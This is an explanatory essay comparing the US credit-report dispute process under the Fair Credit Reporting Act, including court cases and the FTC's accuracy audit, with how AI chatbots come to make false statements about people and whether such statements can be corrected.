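# Correcting What AI Systems Say About People: Lessons from Credit Report Disputes

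## How a credit file and a language model come to say something about a person

A credit report summarizes how a person has borrowed and repaid. In the United States, most credit reports come from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three largest credit bureaus. These companies compile files on people's borrowing and sell reports from them. Lenders read the reports before they approve a loan or set its interest rate, and many landlords, insurers and employers read them too. Since 1970, a federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, has let people file a dispute, a formal claim that an entry about them is wrong or incomplete. The bureau must then check the entry.

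AI systems such as ChatGPT now also make statements about people to anyone who types in a name. Some of these statements are false and damaging, and the people they describe have no correction procedure comparable to a credit dispute. A credit dispute presupposes a record that a clerk can look up, check and change, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer each time someone asks. Whether the credit procedure could also work for chatbots depends a good deal on how each kind of statement is produced.

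### One late payment

An invented borrower, Daniel Smith Jr., lives with his father, Daniel Smith Sr., and misses a credit card payment in March. The bank that issued the card is a furnisher, meaning a lender, debt collector or other body that supplies information to a credit bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes in detail what happens next in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). Reporting is generally voluntary. Lenders do it because the pooled data are useful to them only if their competitors contribute too, and because borrowers pay more reliably when a late payment appears in their credit file.

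Once a month, the bank sends the bureaus a file on all its active accounts in a standard format called Metro 2. For each account, the file lists the borrower's name (with a code for "Jr." or "Sr."), address, phone number, date of birth and Social Security number, along with the type of account, credit limit, up to 24 months of payment history and a status. The mildest late status is 30 to 59 days past due, so if Smith pays ten days late, the account still counts as current. Once the payment is 30 days overdue, the bank reports the account as late in its next file.

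The bureau's software screens the file for blanks and contradictions, such as a new balance on a closed account. It does not check whether Smith paid late. The CFPB found that, as of 2012, the bureaus did not check with consumers or inspect lenders' books, and relied on furnishers to report correctly.

Then the bureau has to work out whose late payment this is. Each of the three bureaus holds files on more than 200 million people and receives updates on over 1.3 billion accounts in a typical month, and no outside register links accounts to people. So the software compares the name, address, Social Security number and birth date in the incoming data with those already on file, and picks the best fit. At least one bureau keeps a single file per person. Another design gives each person an internal number and assembles the file from several databases when somebody orders a report. The CFPB had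 no data on which design works better. Under either one, the software can match an account to a person even if an identifier is missing or slightly different. Requiring an exact match would split a woman's accounts across several files if she changed her name when she married, or signed one application as Elizabeth and the next as Liz.

In June, Smith applies for a car loan. The lender sends his details to the bureau, the software this time matches the request to a file, and the report comes back almost at once, with the late payment in it. The entry can stay there for up to seven years. Usually the lender also buys a score, a number that a formula computes from the report. The most common scores rank borrowers by how likely they are to fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. Scores from FICO, the main supplier of such formulas, generally run from 300 to 850. In a hypothetical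 FICO example reproduced by the CFPB, one card payment 30 days late lowers a score of 780 by 90 to 110 points, but a score of 680 by only 60 to 80. This suggests that a single false entry lowers a score most when the rest of the record is clean.

This description is old, and parts of the system have changed. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023), a review for economists, still describes the same monthly flow but notes changes in the contents. The bureaus have dropped some court records and some debts in collection, and the format now includes codes for "buy now, pay later" loans.

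### The wrong entry and the wrong file

GAO's *Consumer Reporting Agencies* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists two causes of credit file errors that apply here: the bureau collects wrong data, or it attaches data to the wrong person.

Errors often start with the furnisher. The bank might receive Smith's payment and fail to post it, or post it to another customer's account. It then reports Smith as late in its next monthly file, and screening for blanks and contradictions won't catch the error.

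When a bureau puts one person's information in another person's credit file, the result is called a mixed file. Suppose the bank's block lacks the "Jr." and a clerk has swapped two digits of the Social Security number. The name and address now fit both the father and the son, and the software may put the son's late payment in the father's file. Strangers' files can also get mixed, since many people share a surname. The 2000 census counted more than 2.3 million Americans with the surname Smith. Files can also change without any new mistake by a lender. According to Gibbs and colleagues, bureaus merge and split files when they receive better identifying information or change their matching algorithms.

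A mistaken late payment in a credit file can be traced to a specific entry and to the bank that supplied it. It appears each time somebody orders the report, until the bank sends a different status or the bureau removes the entry.

### "Who is Daniel Smith?"

Now suppose the car dealer puts this question to a chatbot. The chatbot is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict, and so to write, text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the learning with a sentence to complete: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." (OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A provider is the company that develops a model or offers it to the public.) Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. The training procedure compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers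 that determine what it writes. The procedure repeats this over datasets that OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts at trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of what people put on the web is about other people, so the training text includes personal information.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) says that AI models "don't store data like a database". That is right about the format but a little too reassuring about the content, because models can memorize personal data from their training text and reproduce it in answers. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, and they found it easy to make models do it. Still, even a memorized fact about Daniel Smith is stored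 in weights that the model also uses for everything else, not in a row with his name on it.

When the dealer's question arrives, the program uses the weights and the words so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one, adds it to the text and calculates again. After "Daniel Smith was born in", the model might assign 30 percent to "Ohio", 20 percent to "Texas" and the rest to many other places. The answer can therefore be Ohio in one conversation and Texas in another, even though no one has changed the model.

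Providers can stop the program from choosing tokens at random by setting a control known as temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most likely token. Even then, its answers to the same prompt can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (LLM stands for large language model) reports a test by the AI company Thinking Machines, whose researchers gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch varies with traffic and affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and the order affects the rounding. When two continuations are almost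 equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

An answer generated afresh can still be the same each time. The program works it out again from the wording of the question, so a dealer who asks "What has Daniel Smith done?" starts a different calculation.

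A model can also decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this happens in one of the company's older Claude models. A circuit that is on by default leads to the reply that there is not enough information. A name that is familiar from training, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates a feature that suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" feature, the model fairly consistently produced the claim that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but training has supplied nothing else about the person. If that holds more generally, people with a slight public profile may be more exposed to false claims than celebrities or complete unknowns, though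 Anthropic did not test this.

Many chatbots add retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model to answer from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that ChatGPT does this for only some questions. When it searches through an outside provider, it typically first rewrites the question into one or more search queries. The dealer's answer may therefore rest on current web pages or on the model's weights alone. Retrieval at least provides links that a reader can open. OpenAI advises people to open them, since search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

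A separate program called an output filter may block or change the model's answer before the user sees it. Users noticed one when ChatGPT kept breaking off at the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said, as quoted by ZME Science, that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter does not change the model's weights. Magnussen and Böhme object in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that blocking a name suppresses true statements about the person along with false ones.

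### Four origins of a false statement

Magnussen and Böhme sort false AI statements about people into eight kinds, mostly by what the statement gets wrong, such as a role, a relationship, a date or a place. Where the falsehood entered matters more to anyone who wants a correction. It can enter in four ways, three of which have close counterparts in a credit file.

The source itself may be false or out of date. For example, a newspaper misreports an arrest, and the model repeats the error. This is like the bank's failure to post Smith's payment, since in both cases the system passes on what it received. If the chatbot retrieved the article, a correction by the newspaper can reach the next answer, but if the article was in the training text, the correction doesn't change the model's existing weights.

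A model can also misstate what a true source says. In one of Magnussen and Böhme's examples, a woman had interviewed the rapper Kontra K, and a model called her his wife. Retrieval does not rule out such errors because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a model can draw a wrong conclusion from a document it has been given. Credit files contain similar errors. The CFPB's list of furnisher errors includes accounts reported as a person's own when that person only had permission to use them. But that mistake is in a coded field with few possible values, and a clerk can check it against the loan contract.

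When a language model confuses two people, it makes the same kind of error as a credit bureau that creates a mixed file. A model gives the actor Michael Jordan the basketball player's birthplace, or combines two senators named Grundy, who served a century apart, into one man with two terms of office. A bureau can tell a father from his son by Social Security number and birth date, if the furnisher has supplied them. The dealer's question contained only a name, and most web pages about a Daniel Smith also identify him only by name.

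And then there are statements with no source at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Such output is the plainest case of hallucination, a false statement that the model produces without support in its sources. (Researchers disagree about how much further the word should reach.)

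Kalai and colleagues argue that errors of this sort follow from the statistics of training, even when every sentence in the training text is true. A model can't infer a person's birthday from a pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong after the first stage of training. Later stages could teach it to say "I don't know" more often. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

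A credit bureau's software only sorts and stores what it receives, so it has no step that could invent a late payment. Credit files can still contain fictitious entries. The CFPB mentions credit repair firms that pose as lenders and report loans that never existed, to raise their clients' scores, and identity thieves run up real debts in other people's names. In each case a firm sent in the entry, and the bureau can ask that firm for proof. No firm supplied the language model's "15 June", so there is no one to ask for proof of it.

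## The legal duty to investigate disputes, and how courts have read it

When someone disputes an entry in a credit file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bureau to contact the firm that supplied it. The Act sets out the steps and deadlines in some detail but leaves open how thoroughly the bureau and the firm must investigate. Federal judges have argued about that since the 1990s.

### From a refusal to a corrected file

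Suppose the bureau's software has put the son's late payment in the file of Daniel Smith Sr., and a lender turns the father down for a loan. He may have no idea why, so section 615(a) requires the lender to give him an adverse action notice. Companies owe this notice to anyone they refuse credit, work or housing, or offer worse terms, because of a report. (Section numbers here follow *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the text of the statute published by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act alongside the CFPB. Court opinions mostly cite the U.S. Code, where section 611 is § 1681i.) The notice must include the credit score the lender used, the bureau's contact details and a statement that the bureau did not make the decision. It must also tell Smith that he can get a free copy of his report and dispute what is in it.

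Once a consumer has proved his identity, section 609 gives him access to everything in his file except scores, which he can request separately. The bureau must also name its sources, such as the bank that reported a late payment, and the companies that obtained a report on him in the past year, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment.

He then files his dispute with the bureau, free of charge. These are the main time limits:

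| Step | Time limit | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Person requests a free report after an adverse action notice | 60 days from receiving the notice | 612(b) |
| Bureau provides a free annual report | 15 days from the request | 612(a)(2) |
| Bureau notifies the furnisher of a dispute | 5 business days from receiving it | 611(a)(2) |
| Bureau completes the reinvestigation | 30 days from receiving the dispute | 611(a)(1)(A) |
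| The same, if the person sends more relevant information during the 30 days | Up to 15 days longer | 611(a)(1)(B) |
| The same, if the dispute follows a free annual report | 45 days | 612(a)(3) |
| Furnisher completes its own investigation | Same deadline as the bureau | 623(b)(2) |
| Bureau gives notice that it considers a dispute frivolous | 5 business days from deciding so | 611(a)(3)(B) |
| Bureau sends written results | 5 business days from finishing | 611(a)(6) |
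| Bureau describes how it checked, if asked | 15 days from the request | 611(a)(7) |
| Bureau gives notice that a deleted entry is back | 5 business days from the reinsertion | 611(a)(5)(B) |
| Bureau blocks entries that result from identity theft | 4 business days from receiving the documents | 605B(a) |
| Person sues | 2 years from discovering the violation, and no later than 5 years after it | 618 |

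The bureau must consider all relevant information that Smith submits and pass all of it on to the bank. Section 623(b) requires the bank to investigate as well and report back. If the bank finds a mistake, it has to tell every other nationwide bureau to which it sent the entry, so that Smith doesn't have to dispute it with each one. In a mixed file, though, the bank's record may be correct. The son did pay late, and only the bureau's match is wrong, so the bank's confirmation that the payment was late doesn't show that the entry belongs in Smith's file.

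If the check shows that an item is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the item "cannot be verified", section 611(a)(5) requires the bureau to delete or correct it promptly and to inform the furnisher. Because of the verification rule, Smith does not have to prove his case. If the bank has lost its records, or nobody there answers in time, the bureau must delete the entry. The bureau can't use the 15-day extension to keep looking once it has found an item wrong or unverifiable.

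A bureau may stop investigating early if it reasonably decides that a dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for example because Smith hasn't sent enough information. It must tell him why and what information is missing. A bureau that deletes the entry within three business days can skip the notice to the furnisher and the usual report of results if it promptly tells him by telephone and sends written confirmation and a new report within five business days of the deletion (section 611(a)(8)).

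If the reinvestigation leaves the entry in place, Smith can add a brief statement of his side, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps him write it. In any later report that contains the entry, the bureau must note that he disputes it and include his statement or an accurate summary. If the bureau deletes the entry, it must, if he asks, notify anyone he names who received the old version in the past six months, or in the past two years for employment purposes (sections 611(b) to (d)).

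Because the bank sends a new file every month, a deleted entry could easily return with the next one. The bureau may therefore put the entry back only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. If it does, the bureau must tell Smith in writing which furnisher was involved and remind him that he can add a statement. Section 611(a)(5)(C) also requires the bureau to have reasonable procedures to keep deleted entries from reappearing.

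In two kinds of dispute, a bureau must act largely on documents instead of an investigation. A victim of identity theft can send proof of identity, an identity theft report, a list of the false entries and a statement that the transactions were not theirs. The bureau must then block the entries, though it may refuse or lift the block if it reasonably finds that there was an error or a material misrepresentation, or that the person received the goods or money. Under a 2018 amendment, codified at § 1681i(g), a bureau must delete a veteran's medical debt when it receives proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for it.

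### Which duties a person can enforce

A person can sue for actual damages and legal fees over a negligent violation (section 617). If the violation was willful, a court can instead award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of a particular loss, and can add punitive damages (section 616).

These remedies do not cover every duty. Smith could skip the bureau and dispute the error directly with the bank. Section 623(a)(8) allows this in circumstances that regulators define, and the bank then has to investigate on the same schedule. But section 623(c) bars private suits over that duty, so only federal agencies and state officials can enforce it. Smith can sue over the bank's duty under section 623(b), but that duty begins when the bank receives notice of the dispute from a bureau. Someone who disputes an error only with its source therefore gives up a legal remedy.

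The adverse action notice has a similar weakness. Section 615(h)(8) bars private suits for violations of the section and leaves enforcement to officials. If the lender never sends Smith a notice, he may not find the false entry, and he cannot sue under this section over the missing notice.

### What Congress added in 1996 and 2003

The original Act put almost all the duties on bureaus. The FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) explains that companies that used reports had to give certain notices, but furnishers, such as banks, had no duties. A bank could misreport a payment, confirm its own mistake when the bureau called, and face no liability under the Act.

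Several parts of the present procedure date from 1970. The old wording in the U.S. Code required bureaus to reinvestigate disputed information and to delete it if it was inaccurate or they could no longer verify it. Contradictory information in a file was not in itself a reason to treat a dispute as frivolous. But the only deadline was "a reasonable period of time".

In 1996, Congress replaced that phrase with the 30-day limit and added the written results and the restrictions on reinsertion. It also required furnishers, for the first time, to report accurately and investigate disputes, which the FTC's staff considered the most significant change. The dispute procedure now included a second party that could, at least in theory, look at the underlying account.

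The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 gave people a free report each year from the nationwide bureaus, created the identity theft block, and led to the rules on disputing directly with a furnisher. It also made a smaller change that matters in nearly every case below. The statute had required bureaus only to "reinvestigate", and Congress changed this to a "reasonable reinvestigation to determine whether the disputed information is inaccurate". Some courts had already read a standard of reasonableness into the old text. Congress did not make the same change to the furnisher's duty, and section 623(b) still requires only "an investigation".

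### Accuracy, and protection from defamation suits

Before anyone files a dispute, section 607(b) already requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports. A bureau that publishes a false entry despite reasonable procedures has not broken the rule, so a plaintiff has to show what was wrong with the procedures as well as with the report.

How much the standard demands is debatable. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, proposes that states with similar laws require bureaus to match all nine digits of a Social Security number. The group says bureaus currently accept a match on seven. A stricter match would mean fewer mixed files but more split ones.

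An entry can also be literally true and still leave a false impression. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Third Circuit Uses Reasonable Reader Standard* (2022) describes *Bibbs v. Trans Union*, in which a federal appeals court heard three such cases together. The borrowers had fallen behind on student loans, and the lenders had closed the accounts and transferred the debts. TransUnion's reports showed zero balances but a status of 120 days past due, which the borrowers said made them look still behind. The court asked how a reasonable reader would understand the whole report, and concluded that such a reader would take the status as historical.

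The court also rejected the claim that TransUnion had not investigated in good faith. According to CDIA, the credit reporting industry's trade association, that claim failed because the entries were neither inaccurate nor misleading. But in *Norman v. Trans Union* (2020), a trial court in Pennsylvania rejected the idea that a person must prove an error before a bureau has to investigate, and let a class action go ahead. The National Law Review advised bureaus to investigate every disputed item, because a weak investigation is easier to defend than none. A dispute is therefore enough to trigger the duty, but someone who sues over a poor investigation will often lose if the entry was correct.

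Bureaus received partial immunity in return for opening their files, which could otherwise have supplied evidence for lawsuits against them. Under section 610(e), a person generally cannot sue a bureau, a furnisher or a user of a report for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence based on information that the Act made them disclose. The immunity does not cover suits under the Act itself, or false information furnished "with malice or willful intent to injure". People with a false entry will rarely have evidence of malice, so most of them have to rely mainly on the dispute procedure and the Act's own remedies.

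### How much investigation is enough

The leading case on bureaus is *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (Judge Cowen, 1997). Jennifer Cushman was a student when somebody, possibly a member of her household, applied for American Express, Citibank and Chase cards in her name in the summer of 1993. The person ran up about $2,400 and did not pay, and the three cards appeared in Cushman's credit file. She learned of it from a debt collector a year later and told TransUnion that a third party must have obtained the cards by fraud.

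A TransUnion clerk called American Express and Chase and asked whether the name, address and Social Security number in their records matched those in the credit report. They matched because the impostor had used Cushman's real details. The clerk also asked whether Cushman had opened a fraud investigation with the lenders, which she hadn't. TransUnion kept those two entries. The clerk could not reach Citibank, so TransUnion deleted that entry, as the rule on unverifiable information requires. Cushman wrote again and offered to sign affidavits, and TransUnion repeated the same check with the same result.

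TransUnion paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected them to complete ten investigations an hour, which comes to six minutes and 75 cents in wages for each dispute. After Cushman sued, TransUnion verified the Citibank account with the bank and put the entry back. Cushman then went to the lenders herself. A Citibank employee compared her handwriting with the signature on the application and determined that it was a fraud, and the other two lenders came to a similar conclusion.

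The trial judge had ruled for TransUnion before the jury could decide. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, reversed. Cowen wrote that a reinvestigation must be "something more than merely parroting information" from the lender. Whether a bureau must go beyond its original source depends on the circumstances, mainly whether the consumer has warned it that the source may be unreliable and how the cost of checking compares with the harm a false entry could do. TransUnion also argued that Cushman's remedy was to add a statement to her file. The court answered that such a statement is for disputes that remain after a reasonable reinvestigation and does not replace one.

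This left a jury to decide whether the investigation was reasonable. Cowen did not hold that every bureau must compare signatures, and the balancing test gives a clerk little guidance on handling a particular dispute. The court also revived Cushman's defamation claim, but the trial court still had to consider whether she had enough evidence of malice to overcome the immunity.

*Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004) raised the same issue for furnishers. Linda Johnson's husband had a credit card with MBNA. When he filed for bankruptcy, the bank told her she owed the balance of about $17,000. She said she was only allowed to use the card and had never been a joint borrower. She disputed the debt with all three bureaus, which passed the disputes to MBNA. Its employees compared her details with a summary in the bank's computer system and confirmed the entry. They testified that they never consulted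 underlying documents such as the application.

MBNA argued that the Act requires "an investigation" and sets no standard for its quality. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland to South Carolina, thought it made little sense for Congress to create a way of correcting errors and then accept a superficial inquiry. It upheld a jury's award of $90,300. MBNA also argued, reasonably, that a deeper search would have found nothing because it no longer had the original application. The court said the jury could still conclude that MBNA should then have told the bureaus it could not verify Johnson's liability for the debt, a reading under which missing documents help the person who disputes.

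Arguments over shallow checks have continued since *Cushman* and *Johnson*. In a later case against Experian, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2006) filed a brief complaining that the trial court had dismissed a claim of parroting without examining how Experian had investigated. The court had found no proof of an initial inaccuracy and had dismissed both the accuracy claim and the reinvestigation claim for that reason.

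### Disputes that turn on the law

Now suppose the bank has posted every payment correctly, but Smith says he does not legally owe the debt. According to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update* (Smith and Bartholomew, 2025), some bureaus and furnishers maintain that the Act requires them to investigate factual disputes but not legal ones.

A common defense of this position is that a bureau is not a tribunal. The Ninth Circuit gave that reason in *Carvalho v. Equifax* (2010), where a patient said she did not owe a medical bill because the provider had not billed her insurer properly. Bureaus collect and pass on information, but they cannot take testimony, and their interpretation of a contract does not bind a lender.

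In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), two borrowers said that TransUnion should stop reporting their high-interest loans from lenders owned by Native American tribes. They argued that the loans were void under the laws of their home states, New Jersey and Florida, but the loan agreements called for tribal law. The Seventh Circuit ruled for TransUnion because no court had declared the loans invalid and a credit bureau was not competent to decide whether state law applied. The court said the borrowers should raise that question in a lawsuit against the lenders, who were also better placed than TransUnion to judge whether their own loans were valid.

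Other appeals courts have since rejected a strict line between law and fact. In *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), TransUnion reported that a woman who had leased a car would owe a large final payment. She said she would owe that amount only if she chose to buy the car. A trial judge called this a legal dispute because it depended on the meaning of the lease. The Second Circuit, in New York, sent the case back. It held that an error can be grounds for a lawsuit even if finding it requires some reading of a contract, as long as the error is "objectively and readily verifiable".

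That test can still defeat a claim. Earlier in 2023, the same court had ruled for Experian in *Mader v. Experian* because whether bankruptcy had wiped out the plaintiff's student loan depended on an unsettled question of bankruptcy law. The difference seems sensible at the extremes, though many disputes will fall somewhere between. A clerk can read a lease to see whether it gives a driver the option to buy, but cannot settle a question on which judges disagree.

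The Fourth Circuit adopted the test for furnishers in *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025). A former tenant disputed a debt collector's report that she owed her landlord for damage to an apartment. The trial court dismissed her case because it considered the dispute a legal one. The appeals court held that the Act does not exclude legal disputes and told the trial court to ask whether the alleged error was objectively and readily verifiable.

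Victims of identity theft have also lost, even though their cases should be easier because "I did not open this account" is a statement of fact. In the Florida case *Milgram v. Chase Bank USA* (2023), an employee opened a card in her employer's name, spent tens of thousands of dollars and paid some of the bills from the employer's bank accounts. The employee pleaded guilty, but Chase still held the employer responsible, reasoning that the payments had made the employee appear to have authority to use the card. The Eleventh Circuit found Chase's investigation reasonable because the remaining dispute was over a question of law, which further investigation would not have answered.

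In *Suluki v. Credit One Bank* (2025), a New York case, Khadijah Suluki said that her mother had opened a card in her name without permission. The bank repeatedly confirmed the account. The Second Circuit ruled for the bank because, in its view, Suluki had not shown that a reasonable investigation could have led the bank to find the information inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. NCLC counts these two rulings, along with one from Texas, among the worst decisions on identity theft.

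NCLC bases its objection on the text of the Act, which orders deletion of information that cannot be verified. Under the courts' test, information can stay on a report because nobody can readily establish whether it is wrong, which shifts the burden from the company that reports the debt to the person who denies it.

The two sides seem to differ over whether an entry means "the bank claims that Smith owes $2,000" or "Smith owes $2,000". The bureau can verify the first with one call to the bank, so the courts' position follows quite naturally from that reading, but the call proves very little about the second. Lenders and scoring formulas use entries in the second sense, which favors NCLC. Still, the courts have a serious practical concern. If any plausible legal objection made a debt unverifiable, borrowers could clear genuine debts from their files by raising one, and reports would become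 less useful to lenders. The criticism is stronger in cases such as *Milgram*, where a criminal court has already established the fraud but the debt stays on the victim's report because of a bank's legal theory.

The CFPB once sided with the critics. Smith and Bartholomew quote its 2023 position that the Act "does not distinguish between legal and factual disputes", and the agency considered turning that into a rule but never did. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) reports that in May 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew almost all its guidance on the Act. It also dropped six lawsuits involving credit reporting, according to the law firm Goodwin, but continued one against Experian over its handling of disputes. For now, whether the duty to investigate covers legal disputes depends largely on which appeals court covers the state where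 a person sues.

### An error that nobody else saw

Sergio Ramirez went to buy a car in California in 2011. The dealer ordered a credit report, and TransUnion included an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car in her own name.

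Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others whose files contained such an alert. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue over the company's careless procedures, because TransUnion had sent their reports with the alert to outside companies during the period at issue. The other 6,332 could not sue over those procedures, although their files contained the same kind of false alert.

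The Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes, and the justices held, five to four, that this requires a concrete harm even when Congress has created a right to sue. The majority found that the harm to the 1,853 closely resembled defamation, where the harm comes from showing a false statement to someone else. It compared an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The 6,332 argued that a lender might have ordered their reports at any time. The Court replied that the risk of a harm that never occurred does not by itself support a claim for damages, though a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm.

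Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to accurate handling of their own file, and that TransUnion had violated it. He also pointed out that state courts need not follow the federal limit. Section 618 allows suits in "any other court of competent jurisdiction", so some people in the position of the 6,332 may still be able to sue in state court.

Smith can still dispute an entry that no lender has seen, and the bureau must reinvestigate it. But if the bureau does a poor job and nobody orders a report before the entry disappears, he will have trouble claiming damages in federal court unless he can show some other concrete harm.

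### The disputes that never reach a judge

NCLC estimates that tens of millions of people dispute entries each year. The FTC brought only 87 enforcement actions under the Act in its first forty years, including cases against lenders, employers and others who misused reports. Private suits are more numerous, but most people with a false entry never sue, and suits that settle usually end without a ruling on whether the investigation was reasonable.

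The existing opinions are a poor sample for other reasons too. Appeals courts often decide whether a case may go to a jury, so they assume that the plaintiff's version of contested facts is true, as Cowen did in *Cushman*. The evidence about clerks and hourly targets comes from one company in the 1990s, and it became public only because a student with lawyers pursued her case through a trial and an appeal. People whose disputes succeed have no reason to sue, so even a complete collection of rulings would be almost useless for estimating how often the procedure works.

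## Audits of how often credit reports are wrong

To estimate how often credit reports are wrong, researchers have to recruit borrowers who may have nothing to complain about, review their reports with them and work out which apparent mistakes are real. Court rulings cannot provide this estimate, and neither can a count of disputes, since many people never look at their reports. Confirming a mistake is difficult because there is no master record of who paid which bill on time. Researchers have only what the borrower says, what the lender says and how the bureau responds to a dispute.

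The fullest audit is the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit* (2012), which Congress ordered in the 2003 amendments. Earlier estimates were too far apart to be very useful. A 1992 study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for the bureaus' trade association implied that 0.24 percent of rejected applicants had been refused credit because of errors, but it counted only people who asked for their report and then got the refusal reversed. In 2004, U.S. PIRG, an advocacy group, found mistakes in 79 percent of reports, including mistakes that would make no difference to a lender.

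### How the FTC ran its audit

The three bureaus drew 200,100 people at random from their databases. FTC staff trimmed the list so that each bureau's share matched the size of its database, then invited 28,549 people in ten waves of letters. People with low scores tend to have more negative entries in their reports, and so more to dispute, but pilot studies had shown that they seldom reply. The staff therefore sent them extra invitations and offered them $75 to take part, compared with $25 for people with above-average scores. Only 3.9 percent of those who received a letter completed the interview. After the FTC dropped two people with unreliable data, 1,001 participants remained, and their scores closely matched the national distribution.

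Each participant received copies of their reports, normally one from each bureau, and reviewed them by phone with a research associate from the University of Missouri–St. Louis or the University of Arizona. The associate could clear up misunderstandings, such as over an unfamiliar company name, and asked how each wrong entry should read. The FTC called an alleged error "potentially material" if it concerned something used to calculate a credit score, such as a late payment, a balance, a debt in collection or an account that belonged to someone else, so a misspelled street name did not qualify.

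For every potentially material error, the associate wrote dispute letters to the bureaus concerned, and the participant signed and mailed them. The team waited at least eight weeks, well beyond the legal time limit for bureaus to investigate a dispute, before ordering new reports and comparing them with the old ones.

A credit score can change over eight weeks for reasons unrelated to a dispute, such as changes in balances or old entries dropping off. FICO analysts therefore worked from a saved copy of each original report. They first calculated the person's score with every alleged error corrected. If the bureau made only some of those changes, the analysts recalculated the score with just the changes it made. Any difference from the original score was therefore due to the dispute alone.

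### From 1,001 people to 52

The FTC counted both people and reports at each stage:

| Stage | People | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,001 | 2,968 |
| Potentially material error disputed | 262 (26.2%) | 572 (19.3%) |
| At least one change after the dispute | 206 (20.6%) | 399 (13.4%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (12.9%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Moved to a better credit tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

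(One more person found an error but chose not to dispute it. Eyssell, Smith and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Information Maintained by U.S. Credit Bureaus*, an article by members of the research team, start from 263.)

The tiers in the last row are FICO's risk classes for car loans. A person who moves to a better tier can expect a lower interest rate. The FTC used tiers because a 25-point rise may leave a borrower in the same tier, while a one-point rise can be enough to reach the next.

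For more than half of the 129 people, the largest score change on any of their reports was under 20 points. Scores rose by 100 points or more on only four reports and fell on 16. A successful dispute can lower a score when the bureau deletes a whole account instead of correcting it, because the borrower's credit history may then look shorter.

Although 79 percent of the people who disputed something got a change, the bureaus changed a smaller share of the disputed entries. Participants alleged 708 errors in credit accounts and 502 in debts in collection, and the bureaus changed 395 and 267 of them, or about 55 percent overall. After the disputes, 97 people had no contested entries left, 109 had received some changes but still had contested entries, and 56 had received no change.

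The sample supports only a rough national estimate. With 52 cases among 1,001 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 3.8 to 6.6 percent. Of the roughly 200 million people with credit files, about 8 to 13 million would have an error serious enough to put them in a worse tier.

### Why one study yields "one in four" and "2 percent"

When the FTC published the results in February 2013, it said in a press release that one in four consumers (262) had identified errors that might affect their scores, one in five (206) had an error that a bureau corrected, and 5 percent (52) had an error that could make loans or insurance more expensive. The release also used "one in 20" for people whose scores changed by more than 25 points, a different group of about the same size. Two years later, the FTC said in another release that about 20 percent of consumers who identified errors (52 of 262)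 had moved to a better tier. The earlier "one in five" was a share of all consumers in the study, not just those who identified errors.

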